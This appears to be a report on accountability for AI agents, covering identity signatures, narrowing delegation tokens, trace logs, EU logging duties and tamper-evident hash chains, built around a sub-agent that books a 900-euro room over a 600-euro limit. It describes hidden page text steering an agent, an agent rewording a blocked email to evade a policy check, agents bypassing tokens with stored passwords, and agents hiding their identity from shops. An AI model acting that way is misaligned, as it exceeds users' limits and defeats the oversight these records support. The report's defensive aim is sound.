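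The address will often identify a company or a product. A company that wants websites to tell two of its agents apart should give each its own keys and key list. But the draft advises against long-lived, globally unique keys, and against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. The hotel may therefore trace a signature to the sub-agent's company and still need that company's records to find the running copy.

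An agent with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because the protocol is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them on later visits. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature. Most web requests have none, including nearly all those people make from their own browsers.

Signatures can make descriptions of agents more useful. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, describes a card on which an agent gives its identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar card in Google's A2A protocol, which agents from different organisations use to find and contact each other. That card contains the agent's name, skills and login requirements. Both cards contain far less than the one Chan and colleagues proposed,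 which would include the agent's goal and previous incidents.

### Delegated authority

The booking site also needs to know whether the traveller authorized the purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and others, defines authenticated delegation as giving an AI system a task in a way that lets third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions its actions require. A signed web request can help verify the first of these, but Web Bot Auth leaves the other two to other standards.

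The paper builds on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one application limited access to an account with another. A calendar application that reads someone's events usually relies on it. The person approves the access, and the application receives an access token, a short piece of data that it presents with each request. An agent can use the same method. A token for the traveller's agent might contain:

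```
{
  "iss": "tripagent-login",
  "sub": "traveller-2291",
  "act": { "sub": "tripagent-4.2:8f31c7" },
  "aud": "travel-services",
  "scope": "flight:book hotel:search hotel:book",
  "max_total_eur": 600,
  "exp": 1790856000
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) signs the token, so nobody can change it unnoticed. The subject (`sub`) is the traveller and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The next fields list which services may accept the token and what the agent may do there. The token expires at noon UTC on 1 October 2026, which `exp` gives in seconds since the start of 1970. All these fields have standard names except `max_total_eur`, which is invented for this example. A booking site would enforce the limit only if it had agreed with the issuer on what the field means, including whether it covers taxes or a second booking.

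An agent that logs in with the traveller's password has no such token. The website then identifies the agent as the traveller, and the agent can do everything the traveller can.

#### Passing the task to the sub-agent

Suppose the flight costs 250 euros, which leaves 350 for the hotel. The user's agent asks the issuer to exchange its token for a narrower one that the sub-agent can use:

```
{
  "iss": "tripagent-login",
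  "sub": "traveller-2291",
  "act": {
    "sub": "roomfinder-2:41d0",
    "act": { "sub": "tripagent-4.2:8f31c7" }
  },
  "aud": "booking-site",
  "scope": "hotel:search hotel:book",
  "max_total_eur": 350,
  "exp": 1790853000
}
```

The traveller is still the subject. The sub-agent is the current actor, and the user's agent is nested inside that entry as the previous actor. The sub-agent cannot book flights, can use the token only at the booking site, and has fifty minutes less to do so. If it tries to book the 900-euro room, the site can refuse.

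The token would also help show who was at fault. If the sub-agent presented a token with a 350-euro limit, then the sub-agent had received the limit, and both it and the booking site ignored the limit. If the token had no limit, the mistake happened earlier, in the software of the company that runs the user's agent.

#### Why permissions should only narrow

Let $P_i$ be the set of actions that an agent at step $i$ of the delegation chain may take, $b_i$ its spending limit and $e_i$ the time at which its permission expires. Permissions narrow, or at least do not widen, if every step satisfies

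$$P_{i+1}\subseteq P_i,\qquad b_{i+1}\le b_i,\qquad e_{i+1}\le e_i.$$

Without this rule, a sub-agent could gain powers that the traveller never granted. The rule also limits the damage from a hijacked agent. Planted text might cause the sub-agent to book a bad room for 350 euros, but it could not make the booking site accept a 900-euro order or a flight booking.

Narrowing each token does not limit total spending. If the user's agent gives a 350-euro token to each of two sub-agents searching in parallel, and both book a room, they can spend up to 700 euros. Someone therefore has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves part of the overall limit before it issues a credential for a single purchase. The first sub-agent to book would use up the 350-euro limit, and the second would be refused.

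#### Why this is hard across companies

Inside one company, a single login service can issue every token and check every step. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) explains why this is harder when a task crosses between companies. It is an individual draft for the IETF that lists problems and requirements without choosing a solution.

The second token shows the booking site's limit of 350 euros but not the original limit of 600, so the site has to trust the issuer not to have widened the permission. Token exchange, the existing standard used in the example, can record who acts for whom, but Reece notes that it gives outsiders no general way to verify that permissions have narrowed at every step. The problem gets worse if the sub-agent's company passes the task to a third company and issues the next token itself.

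The issuer may also be unknown to the booking site. The site can download the issuer's keys automatically, as with signed web requests, but the keys do not show that the issuer's website belongs to the real business whose name it uses. According to Reece, no technical method removes this uncertainty at first contact, although once the two sides have established trust, they can rely on it in later dealings.

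A site that is unsure about a token could ask the issuer each time, but this slows every request, stops bookings whenever the issuer is offline, and lets the issuer see where the traveller shops. If the site relies on stored information instead, it may learn of a cancellation too late. For example, if the traveller withdraws permission at 11:00 and the site last updated its list of withdrawn tokens at 10:45, the sub-agent could still book a room at 11:05. Reece wants sites to know how old their information is and to refuse requests when it is too old. Such a refusal is probably acceptable for a hotel room but could harm a business that needs an answer within seconds.

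Permission to perform a type of action is different from permission to perform it on a particular person's property. A sub-agent may have general permission to change hotel bookings, and a malicious message could trick it into changing another guest's booking. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The booking site has to check both that the agent may change bookings and that this booking belongs to the traveller it is acting for. Giving the agent all of the traveller's permissions would allow the second check, but anyone who hijacked the agent would get those permissions too.

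For important actions, Reece would add a requirement for human approval to the permission itself, and later agents in the chain could not remove it. A rule such as "Ask the traveller before any non-refundable booking" would still apply after the sub-agent took over the task. Each approval would cover one exact booking, including its price, and would work only once. This requirement would have prevented the 900-euro purchase as long as the traveller read the price before agreeing. A cryptographic record can show which text the system committed to presenting, but not whether the person understood it.

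Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism meets all these needs across organisations. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) also treat delegated authority as an open problem in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard. The report covers the standards already available for agents and the work that remains.

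Payment companies have started with the narrower problem of handling agents' purchases. *Provable Authority* reports that in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user authorizes a purchase by signing a mandate tied to the contents of that one transaction, and that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate protocol for checkout. A mandate for a specific 340-euro room could not be used to buy a 900-euro one, but it would not help the traveller if the agent had chosen the wrong city.

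All of these methods assume that the agent uses the permission it was given. An agent on the traveller's computer may also have access to stored passwords or a browser that is already logged in. It can then bypass the token and appear to the website as an ordinary customer. Reece leaves this problem to the people who design the agent's environment and to websites that can distinguish agents from humans.

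### Adoption and the incentive to hide

Companies have made more progress with agents they run themselves. In its live systems, the payments company Block combines OAuth with standards for identifying running software, according to *AI Identity*. On the open web, Web Bot Auth is still a draft. It already has implementations for Cloudflare's servers and a Chrome extension, and a module for the Apache web server supports an earlier version, but these do not show how many agents sign their requests.

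*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes some of the products that these standards would have to reach. It documents 30 highly agentic and widely used products across six areas, including how they interact with the wider ecosystem. The selection favours widely deployed products, so many smaller agents would be left out even if all 30 adopted the standards.

Technical difficulty only partly explains slow adoption, because developers can also lose business by having their agents identify themselves. Suppose a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself but detects only one in five of those that do not. Agents that identify themselves would complete no purchases there, while the others would complete four out of five. A developer would need another reason to have its agent identify itself, such as a law, a contract or better service for agents that sign.

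#### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity illustrates this incentive. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, but the requests to Amazon come from the user's own browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. A distinctive user-agent string would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it, but Perplexity chose not to send one.

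Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The judge found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the customers had given theirs.

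The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They regarded the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user had accessed the store, because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling concerns only the temporary order, so the lawsuit is not over.

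Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon cited security risks. Perplexity replied that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A shop that earns money from advertising may want to block an agent because it serves the customer well, and a signature would then mainly make the blocking more accurate. A shop may also have good reasons to know which customers are agents, since it cannot respond properly to an agent that malfunctions and places hundreds of orders if agents hide what they are.

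The August ruling does not give agents a general right to hide. The judges stressed that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and Ropes & Gray notes that shops can still enforce their terms of service under contract law. The outcome also depended on how Comet works. A court might treat the sub-agent in the hotel example differently because it runs on its company's servers and contacts the booking site directly.

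### Public schemes

Governments could change these incentives by requiring agents to identify themselves or by making it easier to do so. Four current schemes are at different stages and would give the hotel different information.

| Scheme | Form | What the hotel could learn |
|---|---|---|
| NIST project, United States | Planned demonstration and guide | Little at first, because the project starts with agents inside organisations |
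| Agent interconnection standard, China | National standard in seven parts | Possibly a common form of identity for agents from different companies |
| Digital identities for agents, Estonia | Government plan | An agent's official identity, if the hotel's systems can check it |
| Article 50 of the AI Act, European Union | Legal duty | That a caller or chat partner is an AI system |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has the most detailed public proposal of the first three. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how organisations can apply existing standards, including OAuth, to their agents. The project would link agents to specific users, control what the agents may access and connect each action to the agent that took it. It could cover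 agents used for tasks such as managing staff calendars, analysing security data and developing software.

NIST asked for comments until 2 April 2026 on questions as basic as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk scheduled for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources at first, so a company could use the resulting guide to control its own booking agents, but the guide would not cover how a hotel should handle a stranger's agent.

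China's standard deals more directly with agents from different organisations. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, citing the South China Morning Post, describes a unified identity management framework and calls the standard China's first national standard on how agents connect. If both companies in the hotel case used the standard, they would at least share a format for naming their agents, but that format alone would not show whether an agent had exceeded its spending limit.

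Biometric Update also mentions Estonia's plan to assign digital identities to AI agents. Estonia already issues digital identities to its residents, who use them to sign documents and deal with public offices. How useful an agent's identity would be to the hotel would depend largely on whether it can be traced to a responsible person and whether companies outside Estonia can check it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it has a different purpose. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. If the sub-agent phones the hotel, the receptionist should find out that the caller is an AI system. If it sends a booking request to a server, the duty does not clearly apply, because no person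 is involved in the exchange. Even on the phone, the system would not have to name its company or the traveller, or prove that it had permission to spend 900 euros.

#### Agents that people run themselves

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight AI model and connect it to a web browser, with no deployer involved. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so a company that releases a complete open-source agent may still have to build in a notice. But a user who controls the code can delete that notice.

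Under Web Bot Auth, a person with a website could publish a key and sign their private agent's requests, just as a large company could. This is an advantage over a system that accepts only approved deployers. But the same person could also publish a new key at a new address every day, or stop signing and have the agent use an ordinary browser. A shop could require all its customers to verify their identities, but a private agent with its owner's password would still look like the owner.

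When an agent makes a purchase, such as a hotel booking, the payment can usually be traced to a person, so the seller has someone to pursue even if it never learns that an agent was involved. But an agent that posts false reviews or sends threatening messages may leave behind only a throwaway account and a rented internet address.

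## What an activity log records

A verified identifier and a valid token show which agent sent a request and what permissions it had, but an investigator needs the activity log to find out what happened between the traveller's instruction and the 900-euro charge.

### Traces and spans

Engineers usually organise such a log into traces and spans. A trace records one task from beginning to end, such as the traveller's request for a flight and a hotel. A span records one step in the task, such as a room search. (A reasoning trace is something else, although a span can contain one.) Each span has its own identifier, a start and end time, and the identifiers of its trace and its parent, which is the step that started it. An investigator can use these identifiers to arrange the events into a tree and tell which task a search belonged to, even if several tasks were running at once.

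The table shows how the two companies' records of the hotel case might look once joined. "Trip" is the user's agent, `tripagent-4.2:8f31c7`, and "Room" is the sub-agent, `roomfinder-2:41d0`. Permission A lets Trip book flights and hotels for up to 600 euros in total. Permission B lets Room search for and book hotels, with no spending limit. To save space, the table gives only start times, all on the morning of 1 October 2026.

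| Step | Parent | Time | Instance | Principal | Permission | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10:20:00 | Trip | traveller-2291 | A | `start_task("flight and hotel, under 600 euros in total")` | Task started |
| 2 | 1 | 10:20:09 | Trip | traveller-2291 | A | `search_flights(city, dates)` | 14 flights, from 250 euros |
| 3 | 1 | 10:20:31 | Trip | traveller-2291 | A | `book_flight(flight 3)` | Booked for 250 euros |
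| 4 | 1 | 10:20:40 | Trip | traveller-2291 | A | `delegate_hotel(city, dates)` | Room accepts and receives permission B |
| 5 | 4 | 10:20:52 | Room | traveller-2291 | B | `search_rooms(city, dates)` | 18 rooms, 95 to 900 euros |
| 6 | 4 | 10:21:05 | Room | traveller-2291 | B | `open_page(room 7)` | Page loaded |
| 7 | 4 | 10:21:20 | Room | traveller-2291 | B | `request_approval(room 7, 900 euros, non-refundable)` | Approved |
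| 8 | 4 | 10:21:34 | Room | traveller-2291 | B | `book_room(room 7)` | Booked for 900 euros |

This log settles part of the dispute. Trip had the price limit in step 1 but passed on only the city and the dates in step 4, so Room never received the limit. The log also shows that Room found much cheaper rooms, but not why it chose room 7.

The tree leaves out some connections between steps. Step 4 is the parent of step 8, but the booking also depended on the page from step 6 and the approval from step 7. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer those dependencies.

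### Who approved the room?

The log has no field for the approver. Every row contains the traveller's number, but only because both agents were acting for the traveller. The traveller may have seen a price and pressed a button, Trip may have answered Room's question on the traveller's behalf, or Room's software may have treated ten seconds without an answer as consent. The fourteen seconds between steps 7 and 8 are consistent with all three explanations, and each would make a different party responsible.

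Two more fields in step 7 would resolve this:

```
"approved_by": "tripagent-4.2:8f31c7",
"approval_method": "automatic"
```

With these values, the investigator would know that Trip had approved the room without asking anyone.

Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Let $\pi$ be a rule that a program can check against a log $L$, and let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields it needs for this. If one field in $F_\pi$ is missing from every step that could help decide the rule, then

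$$\pi(L)=\bot,$$

which means that nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it has practical consequences. Take the rule "A person must approve every non-refundable booking". A company that stores a million bookings in the format of the table cannot check this rule for any of them, and storing another million would not help.

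Other rules need different fields. The log shows that the agents broke the 600-euro limit, because 250 and 900 add up to 1,150. It also shows that Room followed a rule that sub-agents may use only hotel tools. An auditor could decide two of these three rules, and Nian and colleagues call this share the structural policy decidability rate. The rate depends on which rules the auditor thinks of testing, so a log can score well and still lack a field needed to settle a dispute.

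*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposed internet standard, does include the approver. Its sample record describes a user letting an agent write to a calendar. The record contains the permissions before and after the change, the event that caused it (the user's approval) and the user's identifier. A traveller who agrees to "a hotel booking" has not agreed to pay 900 euros, so a record for the hotel case would also need the room and the price.

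Even a named approver may not have agreed to the particular purchase. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, is concerned about this gap. An agent may be able to show a valid passkey, a cryptographic replacement for a password, even though nobody has verified what the person specifically wanted it to do. The approval record should therefore include the text the traveller saw.

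### What each party can record

No single party could have produced the whole table.

| Party | Can record | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Trip's deployer | Steps 1 to 4 and all the text given to Trip's model | What Room did after accepting the task |
| Room's deployer | Steps 5 to 8 and the message from Trip | The traveller's original request |
| Booking site | The search, the page visit and the order as they arrived, and the payment | The approval, and either agent's reasoning |
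| Traveller | The original request, any approval screen, the final message and the card statement | Almost everything in between |

Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of relevant actions that appear in a log. If steps 2 to 8 are relevant, Trip's deployer has recorded three of the seven, or 43 per cent, even if its own logging is perfect.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar dispute, in which a request for a cheap flight passes through three agents and ends in a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. They want each service to record a request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. This gives investigators a second account of the same event. If Room's log showed an order for a 340-euro room and the booking site's log showed one for 900 euros, investigators would know that at least one log was wrong. The booking site is not neutral, since it may earn a commission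 on the room. The traveller has little evidence, but a saved copy of the original request at least proves that there was a limit.

An agent's log may also leave out what happens after the agent calls a tool. When Room calls `book_room`, the booking site's software makes further calls, such as one to a payment service. If a fault there charged the card twice, Room's log would still show one booking. The software company Traefik Labs has announced a product that covers both the agent's call to a tool and the tool's call to the system behind it. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026), a full investigation still needs the application's own records to show what finally happened. In the hotel case, these are the payment records.

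### What the model had in view

A list of actions rarely explains why an agent took them, because a model's output depends on all the text in its input. The input includes the deployer's standing instructions, the conversation, notes from memory, tool descriptions and everything the tools have returned.

In the table, the result of step 6 is just "Page loaded". Suppose the page contained a hidden line telling agents that guests with a confirmed flight must take room 7, and the hotel removed it the next day. An investigator who had only the page's address would open it and find nothing wrong. If the log had also stored the page's text, the investigator could see that someone had tried to steer the agent. Deployers also have to store their own settings, because they may have changed the standing instructions or the model since the booking.

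Storing the conversation is not always enough either. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the surrounding software often replaces the older parts with a summary. The limit of 600 euros could then appear in the stored conversation but be missing from the summary, and so from the model's input when it wrote the message to Room. To detect this, the log has to contain the exact input of each call to the model.

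Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* how such information helps investigators find the causes of incidents. They distinguish between causes in the system itself, such as its training data, causes in its surroundings, such as planted text, and mistakes in the agent's handling of the task, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Existing incident reports rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browser history, so they recommend that developers and deployers retain some information and give it to investigators on request. In the hotel case, the stored page could reveal planted text, and the recorded reasoning might suggest that Trip had misread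 the limit, though investigators may not be able to rely fully on that reasoning.

Running the agent again is a poor substitute for the original record. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a workshop that the US standards agency NIST held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. They discussed how AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. If Room chose a 120-euro room on the second attempt, it might still have had a reason to choose the 900-euro room on the first.

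Full inputs take up a lot of space if the software saves them naively, because each call to the model repeats the earlier text. Suppose the first input has $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), every later one is $m$ tokens longer, and the agent calls the model $k$ times. Saving every input in full takes

$$kn+m\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens, but saving each piece of text only once takes $n+m(k-1)$. For $n=2{,}000$, $m=3{,}000$ and $k=40$, this reduces 2.42 million tokens to 119,000, about a twentieth. The log then needs only a short list for each call that shows which pieces the input contained, plus a copy of any summary that replaced them.

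### Why ordinary observability tools fall short

Nian and colleagues ask what a log must contain before an auditor can defend a conclusion based on it. They write the conclusion as

$$V=(s,c,\nu,r,\sigma).$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ is its context, and $\nu$ is the finding that it complied with or violated a rule. $r$ is the chain of responsible parties, and $\sigma$ is the protection of the record against later changes. The conclusion is incomplete or untrustworthy if any of these is missing.

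In the hotel case, $s$ is the booking in step 8. The context would include failed attempts, which logs often omit. For example, the booking site might have refused Room's first order because it lacked an approval, and Room might then have resent it with the words "customer has agreed" added. A log of only successful calls would show one ordinary booking. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's e-mail, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. Without a record of the first attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was trying to evade the rule. Refusals are also evidence that a control works, which is why Traefik Labs' product records them alongside approvals.

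Nian and colleagues argue that a company's existing observability tools may not provide all this. Engineers use these tools to find steps that are slow or fail. A dashboard of prompts and tool names may be adequate for that, but it can lack the approvals, the caller's identity, the type of data involved and any protection against changes. The paper cites *AgentOps* (2024), which surveys 17 observability tools and defines types of span for agents, but provides no mechanism for attributing responsibility or protecting the record.

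Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Keeping one trace in twenty is enough to measure how long a room search takes on average, but it leaves a 95 per cent chance that the trace of the disputed booking was not kept. According to Help Net Security, Traefik Labs keeps its audit record separate from ordinary monitoring data and does not sample it.

This argument is about what the tools record by default. A company can add an approver to its spans and keep every trace, so it may not need a separate system. Nian and colleagues also assessed the earlier work themselves, and in their comparison only their own framework covers all five elements. They have not yet used it for a complete audit of a deployed system.

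They did test whether detailed logging slows agents down. Aegis, a program developed by members of the same team, intercepts each tool call, checks it against the deployer's rules and writes a signed record. In 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a weak reason not to keep records. But Aegis recorded which agent made each call more reliably than it recorded the chain of agents behind the call. In the hotel case, its records would show that Room had booked the room, but perhaps not that Trip had left out the limit.

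The team also tested a way to identify which agent wrote a text when logs are missing. The method slightly changes each agent's choice of words, in a pattern that someone with the right key can detect later. When four to six agents worked together on a text, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the tokens to the correct agent. After the researchers removed all the agents' names, agent-level attribution fell to between 22 and 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. The method could help to show which agent wrote a misleading message, but it cannot show who approved a payment.

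Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for systems already in use. Developers would state which actions and phases the system records, which rules an auditor can check, how much of the chain of responsibility is available, what protects the record, and what happens if logs are missing. A traveller's employer could use these cards to compare two booking agents before choosing one.

The paper's central claim is that an agent system must be auditable to be accountable. This is true if accountability means using evidence to decide whether an agent complied and who was responsible. But a law could hold deployers accountable even when the system isn't auditable, by making them pay for any spending above the user's limit, regardless of who was at fault.

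### Joining the records

The joined table depends on both companies using the same trace identifier. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, has a format for passing one along. Trip's software would add a line like this to its request:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90d2b84f3696ab10ce48f2d715-3fa9c06e1b7d5824-01
```

The line contains a version number, the trace identifier, the parent span identifier and a flag that shows whether the sender may have recorded the trace, in that order. Room's software copies the trace identifier into its own spans. The line contains nothing about the traveller, the permissions or the spending limit.

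OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools support, has conventions for naming what the spans contain. Its conventions for generative AI use `invoke_agent` for a run of an agent, `chat` for a call to a language model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. Other fields identify the agent, the conversation and the model. Shared names save an investigator from working out that one company's "lookup" is another's "search". However, because messages and standing instructions may be sensitive, software that follows the conventions should not record them by default, and developers have to turn recording on. A trace can therefore follow the conventions without containing the price limit or the planted text.

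Traces can also break between an agent and its tools. The Model Context Protocol, which is widely used to connect the two, at first had no standard way to pass on a trace identifier, so the tool's server would start a new trace with no link to the agent's. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the protocol put the identifier in the request's metadata, but this works only if the software at both ends supports it.

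Kühlewind and Birkholz's AUDIT proposal would connect permissions and approvals as well as steps. The user's software, the agents and the services each write records with a common trace identifier. Interaction records contain prompts and approvals, and action records contain tool calls. Delegation records show which permissions one agent gave another and under what constraints. Authorization transition records cover changes in permissions, as in the calendar example. In the hotel case, the delegation record for step 4 would show that Trip had passed on permission to book hotels without a spending limit.

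Under one option in the proposal, each agent sends its records to the agent it is dealing with. Trip's and Room's deployers would then each have had the other's records since the day of the booking, before either knew there would be a dispute. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the two companies than an independent store would. They also say their design cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the operators.

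In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for a session to set up a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July. The revised architecture of 7 September is still an individual draft, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. NIST has also been collecting views on how to trace agents' actions across organisations. Biometric Update concludes from a talk about this work that the industry has ideas for supplying evidence but has not worked out what evidence to require and when.

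### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer monitor it.

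For most high-risk systems, Article 12 does not list the fields that a log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Its logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. These people correspond to the approver missing from step 7. No such list applies to hiring agents, so a provider could satisfy a narrow reading of the Article and still leave out who approved a rejection.

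Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both articles apply only to logs under the company's control, so a deployer that runs its agent entirely on a provider's servers and receives no logs may have nothing to keep. The contract between the two companies is therefore very important, because it can determine whether the deployer receives logs.

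The high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

An ordinary hotel-booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so these duties would probably not help the traveller even after 2027. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for a booking. A traveller who reserves a room in October for the following June might not discover a mistake until arrival, eight months later. A retention period that started at the end of the stay would suit this case better.

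### Privacy and missing logs

The text that helps an investigator most is often the most private. A booking agent's full input may include the traveller's messages, home address and medical needs, as well as e-mails from people who have never used the agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as necessary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs conflict with these limits, but they have not established which privacy measures would leave a log detailed enough for an audit. The regulation also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. A traveller could use this right to request parts of both companies' logs, although the companies may withhold material whose disclosure would harm the rights of others.

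Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing sensitive text in shared records with a digest, a short value computed from the text. The company would store the text itself under its own controls, and an auditor who later received it could check that it matched the digest. A digest of a short answer offers little privacy, since anyone can compute the digests of "approved" and "refused" and compare them. Adding a secret random value to the text before computing the digest prevents this. The trace identifier is also a privacy risk, because the airline and the hotel can use it to link their records of the same traveller. For services that don't need to link records themselves, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it.

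Some businesses ask for no-log contracts, which reduce the damage from a data breach at the model's provider. An investigation can still be possible under such a contract, because the deployer can save the same inputs and outputs on its own servers. If neither company saves them, the investigator has only the booking site's records and whatever the traveller kept. The contract should therefore state which company keeps the log, especially if the two would be on opposite sides of a dispute.

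A deployer could also store detailed traces only for users who opt in. Users could then decide whether better evidence is worth the loss of privacy, but they would have to decide before anything had gone wrong. If a tenth of users opted in and 100 bookings went wrong, the deployer could expect about ten full traces, assuming that these users had problems as often as everyone else. Those who opt in may well be more careful than average or use the agent for less sensitive tasks, so their traces could give a misleading picture of the rest. The traveller's consent also does not cover the people whose e-mails end up in the trace.

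A deployer could instead keep different parts of the log for different periods. It might keep the times, instances, permissions, prices and approvals for every booking until some months after the stay, but delete the messages and web pages much sooner unless someone complained. If the traveller complained late, an investigator could still find out who had approved the 900-euro room and where the limit had disappeared, but could no longer check the hotel's page for planted text.

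## Whether a log can be trusted

The traveller may not complain about the 900-euro room for weeks, which gives both companies time to change their logs. Even an unchanged log may leave out some events and describe others wrongly.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since the software wrote them. It is complete if it contains every event it was meant to record, and true if its entries match what happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) takes a similar distinction from the auditing standard ISA 315, which separates whether recorded events took place from whether the records include every event.

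Suppose Room's log contains the entry "10:21:10, requested 120-euro room, sold out". Room never made this request, and a fault in its software produced the entry. The log also omits a second booking, which Room made through a helper program that the logger did not cover. Nobody has edited the file since, so the log has integrity, but it is neither complete nor true. An engineer who noticed the false entry and deleted it would make the log more accurate but would compromise its integrity. Leaving the entry in place and adding a correction below it would be better.

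Most of the technical work concerns integrity because that is the property cryptography can protect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to protect their logs and make tampering evident, but few agent systems do so. Nian and colleagues rank protection from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

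### Hash chains

A hash is another name for the digest described earlier, a short value that a program computes from a text. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any text into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{entry}_i).$$

Small numbers are enough to show how this works. Suppose that Trip, unlike in the log above, did pass on a limit of 350 euros. Room's log has three entries: a limit of 350, an approved price of 900 and a booked price of 900. Let $h_0 = 0$, and let $H$ add its two inputs, square the sum and take the remainder after division by 997. Then

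$$h_1 = (0+350)^2 \bmod 997 = 866,$$
$$h_2 = (866+900)^2 \bmod 997 = 140,$$
$$h_3 = (140+900)^2 \bmod 997 = 852.$$

After the complaint, Room's company changes the limit to 950 so that the booking appears to respect it.

| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Value after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, price limit | 350 | 866 | 950 | 215 |
| 2, approved price | 900 | 140 | 900 | 963 |
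| 3, booked price | 900 | 852 | 900 | 212 |

If the company changes only the limit, an auditor who recomputes the first hash gets 215, while the log still contains 866. If the company also replaces 866 with 215, the mismatch moves to the second entry, where the auditor now gets 963 instead of 140. (This toy function is far too weak for real use, since a limit of 647 also gives 866.)

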